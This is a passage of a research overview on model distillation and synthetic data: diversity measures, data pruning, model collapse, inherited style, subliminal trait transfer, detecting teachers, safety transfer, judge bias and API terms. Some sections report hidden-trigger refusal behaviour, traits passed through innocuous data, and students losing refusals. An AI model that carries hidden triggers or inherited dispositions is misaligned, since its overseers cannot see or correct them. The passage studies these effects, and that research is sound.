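The simplest measures of repetition count n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. Dividing the number of distinct n-grams by the total gives a score that falls as repetition increases. "The image captures a serene scene" and "The image captures a vibrant scene" together contain ten two-word runs, seven of them distinct, so the pair scores 0.7. This method catches stock phrases but misses an idea repeated in new words. The score also falls as a dataset grows, because common word pairs recur, so it is only useful for comparing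 datasets of similar size.

An embedding model can detect repeated ideas. It converts each text or image into a vector, and items with similar content have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Averaging this over all pairs gives one number for the dataset, but Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, show that the average hardly changes between datasets that are already varied, even when one is much more varied than another. In a dataset of $m$ equally large groups, with identical items inside each group and nothing in common between groups, the average dissimilarity (1 minus the average cosine) is $1-1/m$. Going from 2 groups to 4 raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from 20 to 40 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.975.

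Their alternative borrows from ecology, where researchers express the diversity of a population as an effective number of species. Start with a table $K$ of similarities between all $n$ items, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. Divide the table by $n$ and compute its eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$. These add up to 1, and each is roughly the share of the dataset that lies along one independent direction of variation. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

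$$VS=\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

Eigenvalues of zero contribute nothing. For four captions with nothing in common, $K$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The four eigenvalues are all ¼, the entropy is $\log 4$, and the score is 4. For two pairs of identical captions,

$$\frac{K}{4}=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, the entropy is $\log 2$, and the score is 2. If the captions in each pair have a similarity of only 0.5, the score is about 3.5.

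*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score to a family of scores that give different weight to common and rare items. Suppose a set of 100 items contains 90 copies of one item and 10 of another. The ordinary Vendi score is 1.38. The order 0.1 score, which is more sensitive to rare items, is 1.90, and the infinite-order score, which is the most sensitive to duplicates, is 1.11. A developer looking for duplicates would use the infinite-order score, and one worried about losing rare topics would use the order 0.1 score.

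All of these scores depend on how the developer defines similarity, and none measures quality. Random strings of letters would score as extremely diverse, so Friedman and Dieng recommend using the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality.

### How much data a student can do without

*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to shrink a distilled dataset. The researchers had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of each of Alpaca's 52,002 examples from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. Training a 7-billion-parameter model then took 14 minutes instead of 80. When three people compared the 13-billion-parameter versions on 160 prompts, the model trained on the smaller set won 63 times, tied 64 and lost 33.

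This filter selects for accuracy, not for variety, so the comparison doesn't show how redundant Alpaca's data was. The third model that Chen and colleagues trained, on about 9,000 examples picked at random, is more informative. These are the benchmark scores of the 13-billion-parameter models:

| Test | 9,000 random examples | 9,000 filtered examples | All 52,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 38.6 | 38.9 | 38.7 |
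| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 33.4 | 34.4 | 33.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 15.2 | 15.9 | 15.7 |
| Exam knowledge (MMLU) | 45.0 | 46.1 | 47.9 |

Discarding 82% of Alpaca's examples at random lowered scores by half a point or less on three of the four tests, so most of the examples added almost nothing to those abilities. The MMLU score fell more, by 2.9 points with random selection and 1.8 with the filter. MMLU covers dozens of subjects, so a wider range of examples may help there even when some are wrong.

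Studies of visual instruction data, which pairs images with questions and answers, report a similar pattern. In *CoIDO*, Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2025) sorted the 665,000 examples used to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 into clusters and trained a small scoring model to favour examples that were hard for the student model. They also penalised differences between the clusters' average scores, which stopped the selection from coming entirely from a few clusters. Training on the selected 20% achieved 98.2% of the performance of training on the full dataset, averaged over ten tests.

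Other methods give comparable figures. *DOSE* (2026) reports 96% of full performance on general visual questions with 20% of the data. In *DICS* (2026), performance peaked at 103% of the full-data result with half the examples, then declined as less consistent examples were added. Choosing examples by length gave the best score on a hallucination test but only 89% of overall performance, so preferring short answers is a poor way to remove padding.

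*Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) shows that an average can hide a large loss on a single test. Training LLaVA-1.5 on a random 70% of its data lowered most scores by around a point or less, but lowered the score on MMBench, a multiple-choice test, from 65.5 to 56.0. Choosing the 70% by a measure of how much the image mattered raised the MMBench score only to 57.6. These datasets also mix model-written examples with older human-made ones, so not all of the redundancy comes from teacher models.

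### Synthetic captions against web text

A student model can perform much worse when synthetic text completely replaces human text. Lai and colleagues trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on alt text from the web, on synthetic captions, and on both. They generated the synthetic captions with their own 3-billion-parameter captioner, fine-tuned on human-written descriptions, rather than with GPT-4V. The first column of results gives the percentage of photographs in ImageNet, a standard set with 1,000 categories, that CLIP labelled correctly without further training. The second gives the percentage of COCO images for which it ranked a correct caption first.

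| Training text | Labelling ImageNet photographs | Finding the right caption |
|---|---|---|
| Alt text | 65.7 | 54.2 |
| Short synthetic captions | 49.1 | 57.0 |
| Longer synthetic captions | 27.3 | 52.3 |
| Alt text and short captions | 66.6 | 66.7 |
| Alt text and longer captions | 66.2 | 65.8 |

Lai and colleagues attribute the losses partly to narrower vocabulary and knowledge. CLIP can hardly learn the name of a dog breed from captions such as "a brown dog". The best results came when about 40–50% of the text was alt text. Using a language model to merge the alt text and the generated caption into one caption worked less well than training on both.

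However, the damage is less than the fall to 27.3 suggests. The test uses short phrases such as "a photo of a" followed by a label, which look nothing like a long caption. When Lai and colleagues kept the image half of CLIP and trained a simple classifier on top of it, the model trained on longer captions scored 75.7, against 78.3 for the one trained on alt text. Its representation of images was nearly as good, and most of the gap came from matching images to short labels.

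The best mixture also depends on the model being trained. For a vision-language model, the longest synthetic captions alone gave the best average score after fine-tuning, 58.7 against 57.6 for alt text. Adding other kinds of synthetic caption lowered that average. An image generator did best with longer captions and alt text together.

*Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off in a Meta model trained on billions of images and videos from Facebook and Instagram. Training on captions from an internal Meta model, rather than captions written by users, made the new model better at finding the right video for a text but less accurate at classifying videos. Mishra and colleagues suspected repetitive phrasing and found repetition in about 3% of the video captions, which seems too little to explain much of the loss. Missing names and categories, as in the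 CLIP experiments, are at least as likely a cause, but they did not test the two explanations separately.

### Similar answers from different providers

A developer might buy answers from several companies, hoping to avoid one teacher model's habits. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested how different those answers would be. The study took 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models. It reported detailed results for 25 of the models.

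When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.81, and both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" in descriptions of iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data pipelines and contamination with synthetic data as possible causes, but could not examine how the companies had trained the models. Distillation would produce this pattern, but so would learning from the same web pages or from raters with similar tastes.

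The similarity scores also need a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues use the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, between 0.1 and 0.2, as a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that, because they share a topic and a format. The paper measures the similarity between answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. It sorts the answers by idea in two ways, by having a language model label them and by clustering their embeddings.

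| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, by language-model labels | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, by clusters of embeddings | 61% | 32% |

Some of the convergence is real, since the original pairs exceed a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest averages Jiang and colleagues found between models. For those pairs of models, the similarity score alone is not evidence that their answers contained the same ideas.

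The content of the answers is more informative. In the original data, 90% of answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river. But people have used that metaphor since Heraclitus, and neither group has a sample of human answers to compare with the models'. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

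### Repeated rounds of training on model output

The concern about variety is greatest when models train on the output of models that were themselves trained on model output. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts the best-known study, in which Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that training indiscriminately on model output causes irreversible defects. In this effect, which researchers call model collapse, rare events disappear from the model's output and its behaviour narrows.

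Variety is lost partly by chance. If 1% of captions mention a rare bird and the next model trains on only 100 captions, there is a 37% probability that none of them mentions it. The bird is then permanently lost from the captions that later models train on. With millions of captions, such losses matter only for very rare things.

A low sampling temperature does more damage, because it makes likely answers even more likely. If a teacher gives the less common of two answers a probability of 10%, each model's outputs are sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to train the next, and every student exactly matches the answer frequencies in its training text, then the first student gives that answer 4.2% of the time, the second 1.1% and the third 0.2%. Ordinary distillation stops at the first student, but that step alone removes more than half of the rare answer's share.

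Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the danger comes from throwing the real data away, and that keeping it and adding synthetic data to it prevents collapse. A small calculation shows why that helps. Let each round estimate an average from its data, then generate $n$ new numbers around the estimate with variance $\sigma^2$. The first round uses $n$ real numbers. After $t$ rounds, the expected squared error of the estimate is

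$$\text{replacing the data: }\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,t\qquad\qquad\text{accumulating it: }\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\frac{1}{s^2}$$

When each round's data replaces the earlier data, every round adds the same amount of error. When the data accumulates, the new batch in round $s$ makes up only $1/s$ of the data, so its error counts for less each round, and the total error never exceeds 1.65 times that of the first round. After ten rounds, the error is 10 times the first round's with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation. Even with accumulation, the error never falls below its first-round level, which fits the objection in *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) that accumulation cannot make a model better from round to round.

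Theorists disagree about how much synthetic data is safe. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving with more data. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, derive a minimum rate of human data that guarantees stability. They show that an earlier bound can become meaningless for models with very many possible outputs, and call the exact minimum an open question.

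Pretraining experiments are more encouraging. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters at Meta. A 7-billion-parameter open-weight model produced the synthetic text, either by rephrasing web pages or writing textbook chapters from keywords. With a mix of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text, large training runs reached the same loss five to ten times faster than with web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text.

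Textbooks were riskier than rephrased text. A dataset of one-third textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but two-thirds textbooks did worse than web text, and textbooks alone did much worse. The difference between textbooks and rephrased text is plausible because a rephrased page keeps the facts and topics of its source, whereas a textbook written from keywords contains only those the teacher model produces. Kang and colleagues see signs of model collapse in the textbook results and none in the rephrased ones. They tested only one round of training, so their results are weak evidence of what would happen over several.

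*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives stricter limits for fine-tuning a model on its own unfiltered output. It reports stable performance with up to 20% synthetic data and losses of 8–15% beyond 30%. I would not build a rule on these thresholds.

The paper lists about 10% of Self-Instruct's training data as synthetic, but GPT-3 wrote nearly all of the data. Errors like this make the paper's other figures harder to trust.

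A model can even improve after a single round of training on its own text. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had small base models write text without a prompt, then fine-tuned each model on its own unfiltered text. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters improved at reasoning, mathematics and programming, although one of the gains in mathematics soon faded. A LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters improved only on comprehension tests.

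The match between source and student mattered more than the strength of the source. The Qwen student learned most from its own text, less from a larger model of the same generation, still less from a newer and more capable Qwen model, and least from LLaMA. This ranking resembles the OpenThoughts result, in which QwQ was a better teacher than the stronger DeepSeek-R1. It also suggests that adding a teacher from another company for variety can reduce how much the student learns.

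### Remedies and their measured effects

The usual way to remove duplicates is to compare each new example with those already in the dataset and discard it if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Self-Instruct compared the wording of its instructions in this way. Thresholds on embedding similarity need more care because examples with different ideas can still score highly. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, 20–32% of pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, so a filter set at that level would delete much of the dataset's variety. The selection studies do not separate the benefit of removing duplicates from that of removing bad examples, so the value of deduplication for distilled data is uncertain.

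Developers can also ask for variety in the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues requested metaphors on twelve topics from 15 models, using a plain prompt and five reworded ones. The strongest reworded prompt, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, raised the effective rank of the pooled answers, a measure closely related to the Vendi score, from 44 to 120. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify, but the share of answers it could not classify roughly doubled. New prompts clearly vary the wording but probably vary the ideas less.

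Changing how the model picks its words achieved less. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which is meant to increase variety, but it reduced only the most extreme repetition. The figures for all pairs in the table above come from that test.

Rewriting generated text can remove its stock phrases. Mishra and colleagues had a small Llama model rewrite each video caption vividly in under thirty words. They say this effectively eliminated the repetition, but give no figures on whether it restored the lost classification accuracy.

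The same team has a stronger result for a narrow range of topics, although it comes from captions written by users. They removed some examples of common concepts and repeated examples of rare ones, which raised accuracy on ImageNet from 65.4% to 72.7%. A dataset can therefore become more useful while containing more exact copies.

Padding has to be filtered at a finer level than whole examples, because the useless words sit inside useful examples. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* describes a method that selects both examples and individual tokens according to how much the image helps to predict them. A phrase such as "pleasing to the eye" is easy to predict without the image, so it would contribute little to the student model's training. Adding token selection to the selected 70% of the data raised the MMBench score from 57.6 to 66.3, slightly above the 65.5 from training on all the data.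 It also lowered the rate of invented objects on the CHAIR test to 47.0%, from 52.9% with the full data.

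## Style, identity and safety behaviour passed from teacher to student

A student model picks up habits from its teacher that nobody chose to teach it, and stock phrases are the most visible. Some students also give the teacher's name as their own, and some copy its attitude to risk from answers unrelated to risk.

### Recognisable style

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models, including ChatGPT and Claude, had written an answer. After training on 10,000 answers from each model, it was correct on 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing.

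They then fine-tuned two different base models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, on the same ChatGPT conversations. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above chance. In the reverse experiment, they fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time. The recognisable style came mostly from the fine-tuning data and very little from the base model.

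Rewriting the data would not remove the teacher's style. When another model paraphrased five chat models' answers or translated them into Chinese, a classifier still identified which model had written the original more than 91% of the time. It was right 58% of the time when the answers were reduced to one-paragraph summaries, so the models also differ in what they mention.

By late 2026, frontier models could do this without a trained classifier. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of those from the other eight companies. The frontier models usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT.

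Desai and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible reason why Kimi's texts are mistaken for Claude's and Qwen's for GPT's. Familiarity is another possible reason, since *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that models tend to attribute any good writing to GPT or Claude. That bias could account for many of the errors, but it would not explain this pairing on its own.

Training on synthetic data does not always strengthen a model's habits. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, expected such data to reinforce a known shortcut in Llama 2, treating one sentence as following from another if it reuses the same words. The predicted pattern appeared clearly at only one of six starting points.

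### Models that give another company's name

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) collected early cases of identity confusion, in which a model names the wrong maker. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, seemed to accept that OpenAI had developed it and sent a user to OpenAI's developer pages. A later survey, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, asked 102 models about their identity, and 36 named a different model at least once. Kimi K2.5 introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi". *Who do LLMs self identify as* asked each question five times and found a wrong name in about 8% of short answers, usually ChatGPT or Claude.

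Distillation is an obvious explanation when a model gives another model's name as its own, because training on answers in which the teacher names itself makes the student more likely to repeat that name. But a model could also learn the name from the web, which is full of conversations with ChatGPT. When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in reply to one prompt and DeepSeek in reply to another, which is poor evidence that Anthropic trained Claude on DeepSeek's outputs.

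Models also identify themselves less precisely without the hidden instructions that a chat service normally supplies. When Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were without those instructions, they gave the right family but not the right version. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave the right family in 314 of 320 trials.

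A developer can train a model to stop giving the wrong name, or filter that name out of the training data. RedUSERS's *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* (July 2026) reported that Kimi no longer introduced itself as Claude. A model's use of its correct name is therefore not evidence that it was trained without another developer's model as a teacher.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered the lists to remove any reference to the trait, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. The student came to prefer owls too. A control student trained on numbers from an unmodified teacher did not.

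van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and added politicians. Each teacher wrote 30,000 lists, of which they used 10,000. Among Qwen students asked about politicians, the control named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, and the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. Qwen also became less likely to refuse the question. This is a large political shift by one narrow measure, since naming a favourite politician is not the same as holding a set of views.

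The effect was weaker when the teachers wrote chess moves instead of numbers, and Ministral showed almost no effect. Some animals became less popular with students trained on numbers from teachers that favoured them.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the shared starting point. In simplified form, suppose a trait shifts the teacher's parameters by a small amount $d$. On a given input, this changes the teacher's output by about $Jd$, where $J$ records how strongly each parameter affects each output. The student starts from the original parameters and takes one training step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference between the two outputs. Its parameters then shift by $\eta J^{\top}Jd$, and the overlap between the two shifts is

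$$d\cdot(\eta J^{\top}Jd)=\eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the input is about. Training the student to copy the teacher's numbers therefore moves its parameters towards the teacher's, and the student can acquire the trait as a result.

This covers a teacher whose parameters have changed, but an instruction such as "You love owls" doesn't change any parameters. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that such an instruction acts much like adding one fixed vector to the teacher's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all the effect disappeared.

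### Students with a different base model

If the student starts from different parameters, $J$ is different too, and the guarantee no longer applies. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested this with a Qwen teacher trained to count letters, which it did with 97.6% accuracy. Students trained on its answers to unrelated instructions. A student with the same base became better at counting letters, though it stayed far below the teacher. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

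Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, searched more extensively, using many training settings and small models whose starting parameters and pretraining data they could vary. They counted the runs in which a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control did.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
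|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo models with different starting parameters and data | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer does not require a shared base model, but without one the effect was usually tiny. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often followed training long enough to damage the student's general language ability. Transfer was more reliable when students trained on the teacher's full output probabilities, which customers of closed models rarely get.

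A large hidden transfer through unrelated data looks unlikely when someone trains a Llama or Qwen model on GPT's or Claude's answers. Companies that distil their own models have more reason to worry, as does anyone who trains an open-weight model on the outputs of a fine-tuned version of the same model. Customers of a closed service may do this unknowingly, because they may not know that the service runs on a fine-tuned open-weight model.

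Ordinary answers, by contrast, can carry a disposition between unrelated models through their content. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid them. They then had both copies and the original answer the same science and reasoning questions, and trained student models only on the correct answers, none of which involved a harmful request or a refusal. The table shows how often each model avoided harm in a separate set of workplace dilemmas.

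| Model | Risk-accepting version | Original | Risk-avoiding version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (teacher) | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on its answers | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| IBM's Granite-4.1-8B trained on its answers | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The effect was weaker with a Mistral teacher, and Granite's students hardly differed from one another. Tang and Yen also built their teachers to be very unlike each other, so students of two commercial models would probably differ less.

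The two modified teachers would have chosen different words at about 2% of positions in the answers. Leaving those positions out of training shrank the gap between students by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen. A closed model's customer could not do this, because finding the positions requires both teachers' predictions. Having another model paraphrase the answers did not remove the gap.

Developers can also train for political behaviour on purpose. Anthropic reports that accounts it traced to DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, and infers that these were training data to teach models to steer conversations away from such topics. It does not report measuring the effect on DeepSeek's models.

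### Statistical evidence of a particular teacher

A student's inherited habits can help identify its teacher. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that shared word sequences did not reliably identify the teacher, but that students copied their teachers' patterns of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, used the student's probabilities instead. Simply asking which teacher's text the student finds most predictable fails, because some text is easy for any model to predict. They therefore compared the student $S$ with an earlier version of itself, $R$. If $\ell_M$ is model $M$'s average loss per token on a candidate teacher's text, the score is

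$$f=\ell_R-\ell_S$$

A high score means that the text became more predictable between the two versions. For 19 students that the researchers trained themselves, the highest score always identified the right teacher from four candidates. It also identified DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven publicly released R1 students they tested. When they scored R1's final answers without its reasoning traces, the highest score identified R1 for none of the seven. Outsiders can't get full traces from most closed models, so the method is weakest for the teachers most often in dispute.

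It is harder to tell whether the real teacher is among the candidates at all. To name a teacher, the researchers required a clear lead over the second-best candidate on two sets of prompts. With the real teacher on the list, the test identified it for 13 of the 19 students. With the real teacher removed, the test wrongly named another model for none of the 19 when the threshold had been set using other students of the same teacher, and for five when it had not. Even zero in 19 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%. Every model in these trials had a teacher, so the figures don't show how often the test would name one for a model trained without a teacher.

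When applied to Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the method points to DeepSeek-R1 as a teacher. Rawat and colleagues treat this result as preliminary, but if it is right, the QwQ traces in OpenThoughts derive partly from R1's outputs.

A provider can get firmer evidence by marking its outputs in advance. In a common scheme, a secret key and the preceding words determine which half of the vocabulary counts as green at each position, and the model chooses green words slightly more often. Ordinary text is about 50% green. If a suspected student writes 10,000 words that are 51.5% green, the excess is three standard deviations. If the words were independent, an excess at least that large would occur by chance about once in 740 tests.

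Xu, Robey and colleagues, in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, designed the mark so that a student would learn it more readily. They use a stand-in student to adjust the teacher's score for each word $v$ in proportion to

$$\Delta_v=p(v)\left(\mathbf{1}[v\in G]-g\right)$$

where $p(v)$ is the stand-in's probability for the word, $G$ is the green half, the bracketed indicator is 1 for green words and 0 for red ones, and $g$ is the stand-in's total probability for green words. The adjustment is largest for words that a student already considers likely. Xu and colleagues report a better balance between answer quality and detectability than with the standard scheme, although a stronger mark still makes the answers worse.

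### Dangerous abilities and lost safeguards

Providers argue that distillation should be restricted for safety reasons because students gain dangerous abilities without the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic says such models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", but its announcement includes no test of a student model.

In OpenAI's experiment with software exploits, students scored higher after training on full reasoning traces than on summaries, which supports the first half of the claim, at least in one field. As for the second half, some safeguards, such as checks on customers' accounts and filters that block requests, operate outside the model, so training on its answers cannot copy them.

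A student can learn refusals from its teacher, but a developer who asks the teacher only about maths and programming will collect hardly any. The student may even lose refusals it already had. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families more likely to comply with harmful requests. Distillation authorised by the teacher's owner carries the same risk, as does other fine-tuning on harmless data.

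Safe behaviour also appears to transfer. In Tang and Yen's experiment, training on answers from the risk-avoiding Qwen teacher made students more careful than they had been before distillation. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trained students on teachers' reasoning about safety and found that the students' safety varied with the teacher, but not simply with its size or ability.

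Refusal habits seem to transfer less predictably than attitudes to risk. Granite complied with 7% of the harmful requests in one test after learning from the risk-accepting teacher, and with 9% after learning from the original. In *SafeSteer* (2026), a teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, but its student did not become over-cautious. The method, however, was designed to pass on only part of the teacher's behaviour. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers that refused whenever a hidden trigger appeared. Students inherited little of this behaviour when trained on the teachers' text, but could inherit much more when trained on their probabilities.

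A student's later training may matter more than its teacher. Tang and Yen further trained the risk-accepting teacher's Qwen student using DPO on safety preferences, and its compliance with harmful requests fell from 20.5% to 4%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts raised it to 60%. Even after DPO, the student avoided harm in only 39% of the workplace dilemmas, compared with 52% for the original teacher's student. Restoring refusals can therefore leave a difference in behaviour that a test of refusals would miss.

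### Judges from the teacher's family

Inherited style can also distort evaluation, because GPT-4 was the usual judge for students of GPT-4 and GPT-4V. If a judge scores its own style higher, it will also give higher scores to a student trained to imitate that style. GPT-4o scored its own wrong captions higher than Llama 4 Scout's, which suggests that this bias can outweigh accuracy.

A modest preference is enough to change a ranking. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the quality of the student's answers and a rival's, and $b$ the judge's bonus for familiar style. A standard model of pairwise comparisons gives the student's chance of winning as

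$$P=\sigma(q_1-q_2+b)$$

Suppose a neutral judge would prefer the student 45% of the time, and the biased judge picks the familiar style in 60% of pairs of equal quality. Then $q_1-q_2$ is about −0.20 and $b$ is about 0.41, so the biased judge prefers the student 55% of the time, even though the student is the worse model.

Hiding the models' names no longer does much to stop a judge model from favouring its own company's writing, because frontier models recognise that writing so well. And if Claude usually mistakes Kimi K3's text for its own, a Claude judge that prefers Claude's style would probably favour Kimi K3 too. Questions with fixed answers avoid this problem. For open-ended questions, a developer can check whether the student's lead shrinks when another company's model is the judge, or have people rate a sample for accuracy.

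## Contract terms, copyright and government policy on model outputs

A developer who buys captions or answers from a closed model usually owns them, but the contract forbids using them to train a competing model. The contract binds only the people who agreed to it. A provider has to rely on copyright, trade-secret or computer-access law against anyone else, and none of these clearly fits. The main US proposals of 2026 rely on sanctions and export controls instead.

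### What the terms forbid

The table compares the terms for developers who use a model through its provider's paid API. The terms come from the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as of November 2026, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026).

| Provider | Ownership | Forbidden training | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The customer "owns all Output" | Using output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services | Classifiers and similar models that the customer keeps private; fine-tuning OpenAI's own models through its service |
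| Anthropic | The customer "owns its Outputs" | Accessing the service to build a competing product, including training a competing model | Whatever Anthropic expressly approves |
| Google | Google "won't claim ownership" | Using the service to develop models that compete with it | None stated |

OpenAI's ownership clause was unchanged in August 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page from a service that tracks such documents.

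None of the three companies defines "compete", so it is unclear whether the term covers a university that gives away a captioning model, which does a job OpenAI charges for. OpenAI's first exception suggests a broad reading, since OpenAI would hardly need it if it regarded only rival chatbots as competitors. The exception covers models that mainly "categorize, classify, or organize data", such as spam filters, and only if the customer does not distribute or sell them.

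OpenAI's *Business terms* from 2023, the year of the first GPT-4V captions, had the same ban and nearly identical exceptions. Neither exception would cover a publicly released captioner such as Share-Captioner.

Anthropic's help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* states the rule more broadly, saying that customers need written permission to train any AI model, whether or not it competes with Claude. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* reports a similar rule in the usage policy that took effect on 12 November 2026, which the commercial terms require customers to follow. A customer who wants to train even a small classifier on Claude's labels should therefore ask Anthropic first.

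Google separately prohibits customers from training models on answers that draw on its search results or Maps data, even if those models don't compete with Google's products.

The terms for personal accounts are even stricter. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) prohibit ChatGPT users from automatically extracting output, which rules out most ways of building a dataset.

OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to suspend the accounts of customers who break their rules. Damages would often be small, because both companies generally cap a customer's liability at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. The Alpaca researchers paid OpenAI less than $500 for their data, so under today's caps a customer who bought nothing else would owe no more than that. OpenAI lifts its cap for wilful misconduct, which could well include knowingly training a competitor. Anthropic's cap has no such exception,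 but it applies only as far as the law allows.

### A caption's path to a stranger

Suppose an account holder has GPT-4V describe a photograph of a harbour. A researcher then publishes the caption in a dataset, and a stranger downloads the dataset to train a vision-language model.

OpenAI's terms bind the account holder, who agreed to them. The account holder may print a GPT-4V caption in a book or use it to train a private classifier, but may not use it to train a competitor to GPT-4V.

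The researcher is in the same position if they generated the caption themselves or worked under the same account. OpenAI's list of restrictions does not ban publishing output. Anthropic's terms are riskier for a publisher because they also forbid customers to "support any third party's attempt" to build a competing product. Releasing Claude's answers as training data for chat assistants might count as support.

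Someone who only downloads a dataset of model outputs has not agreed to the developer's terms of use. Hartford, in *Demystifying OpenAI’s Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, argues that the owner of an output may release it under a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0. In Hartford's view, others may then train competing models on it, because OpenAI's restrictions do not follow the data.

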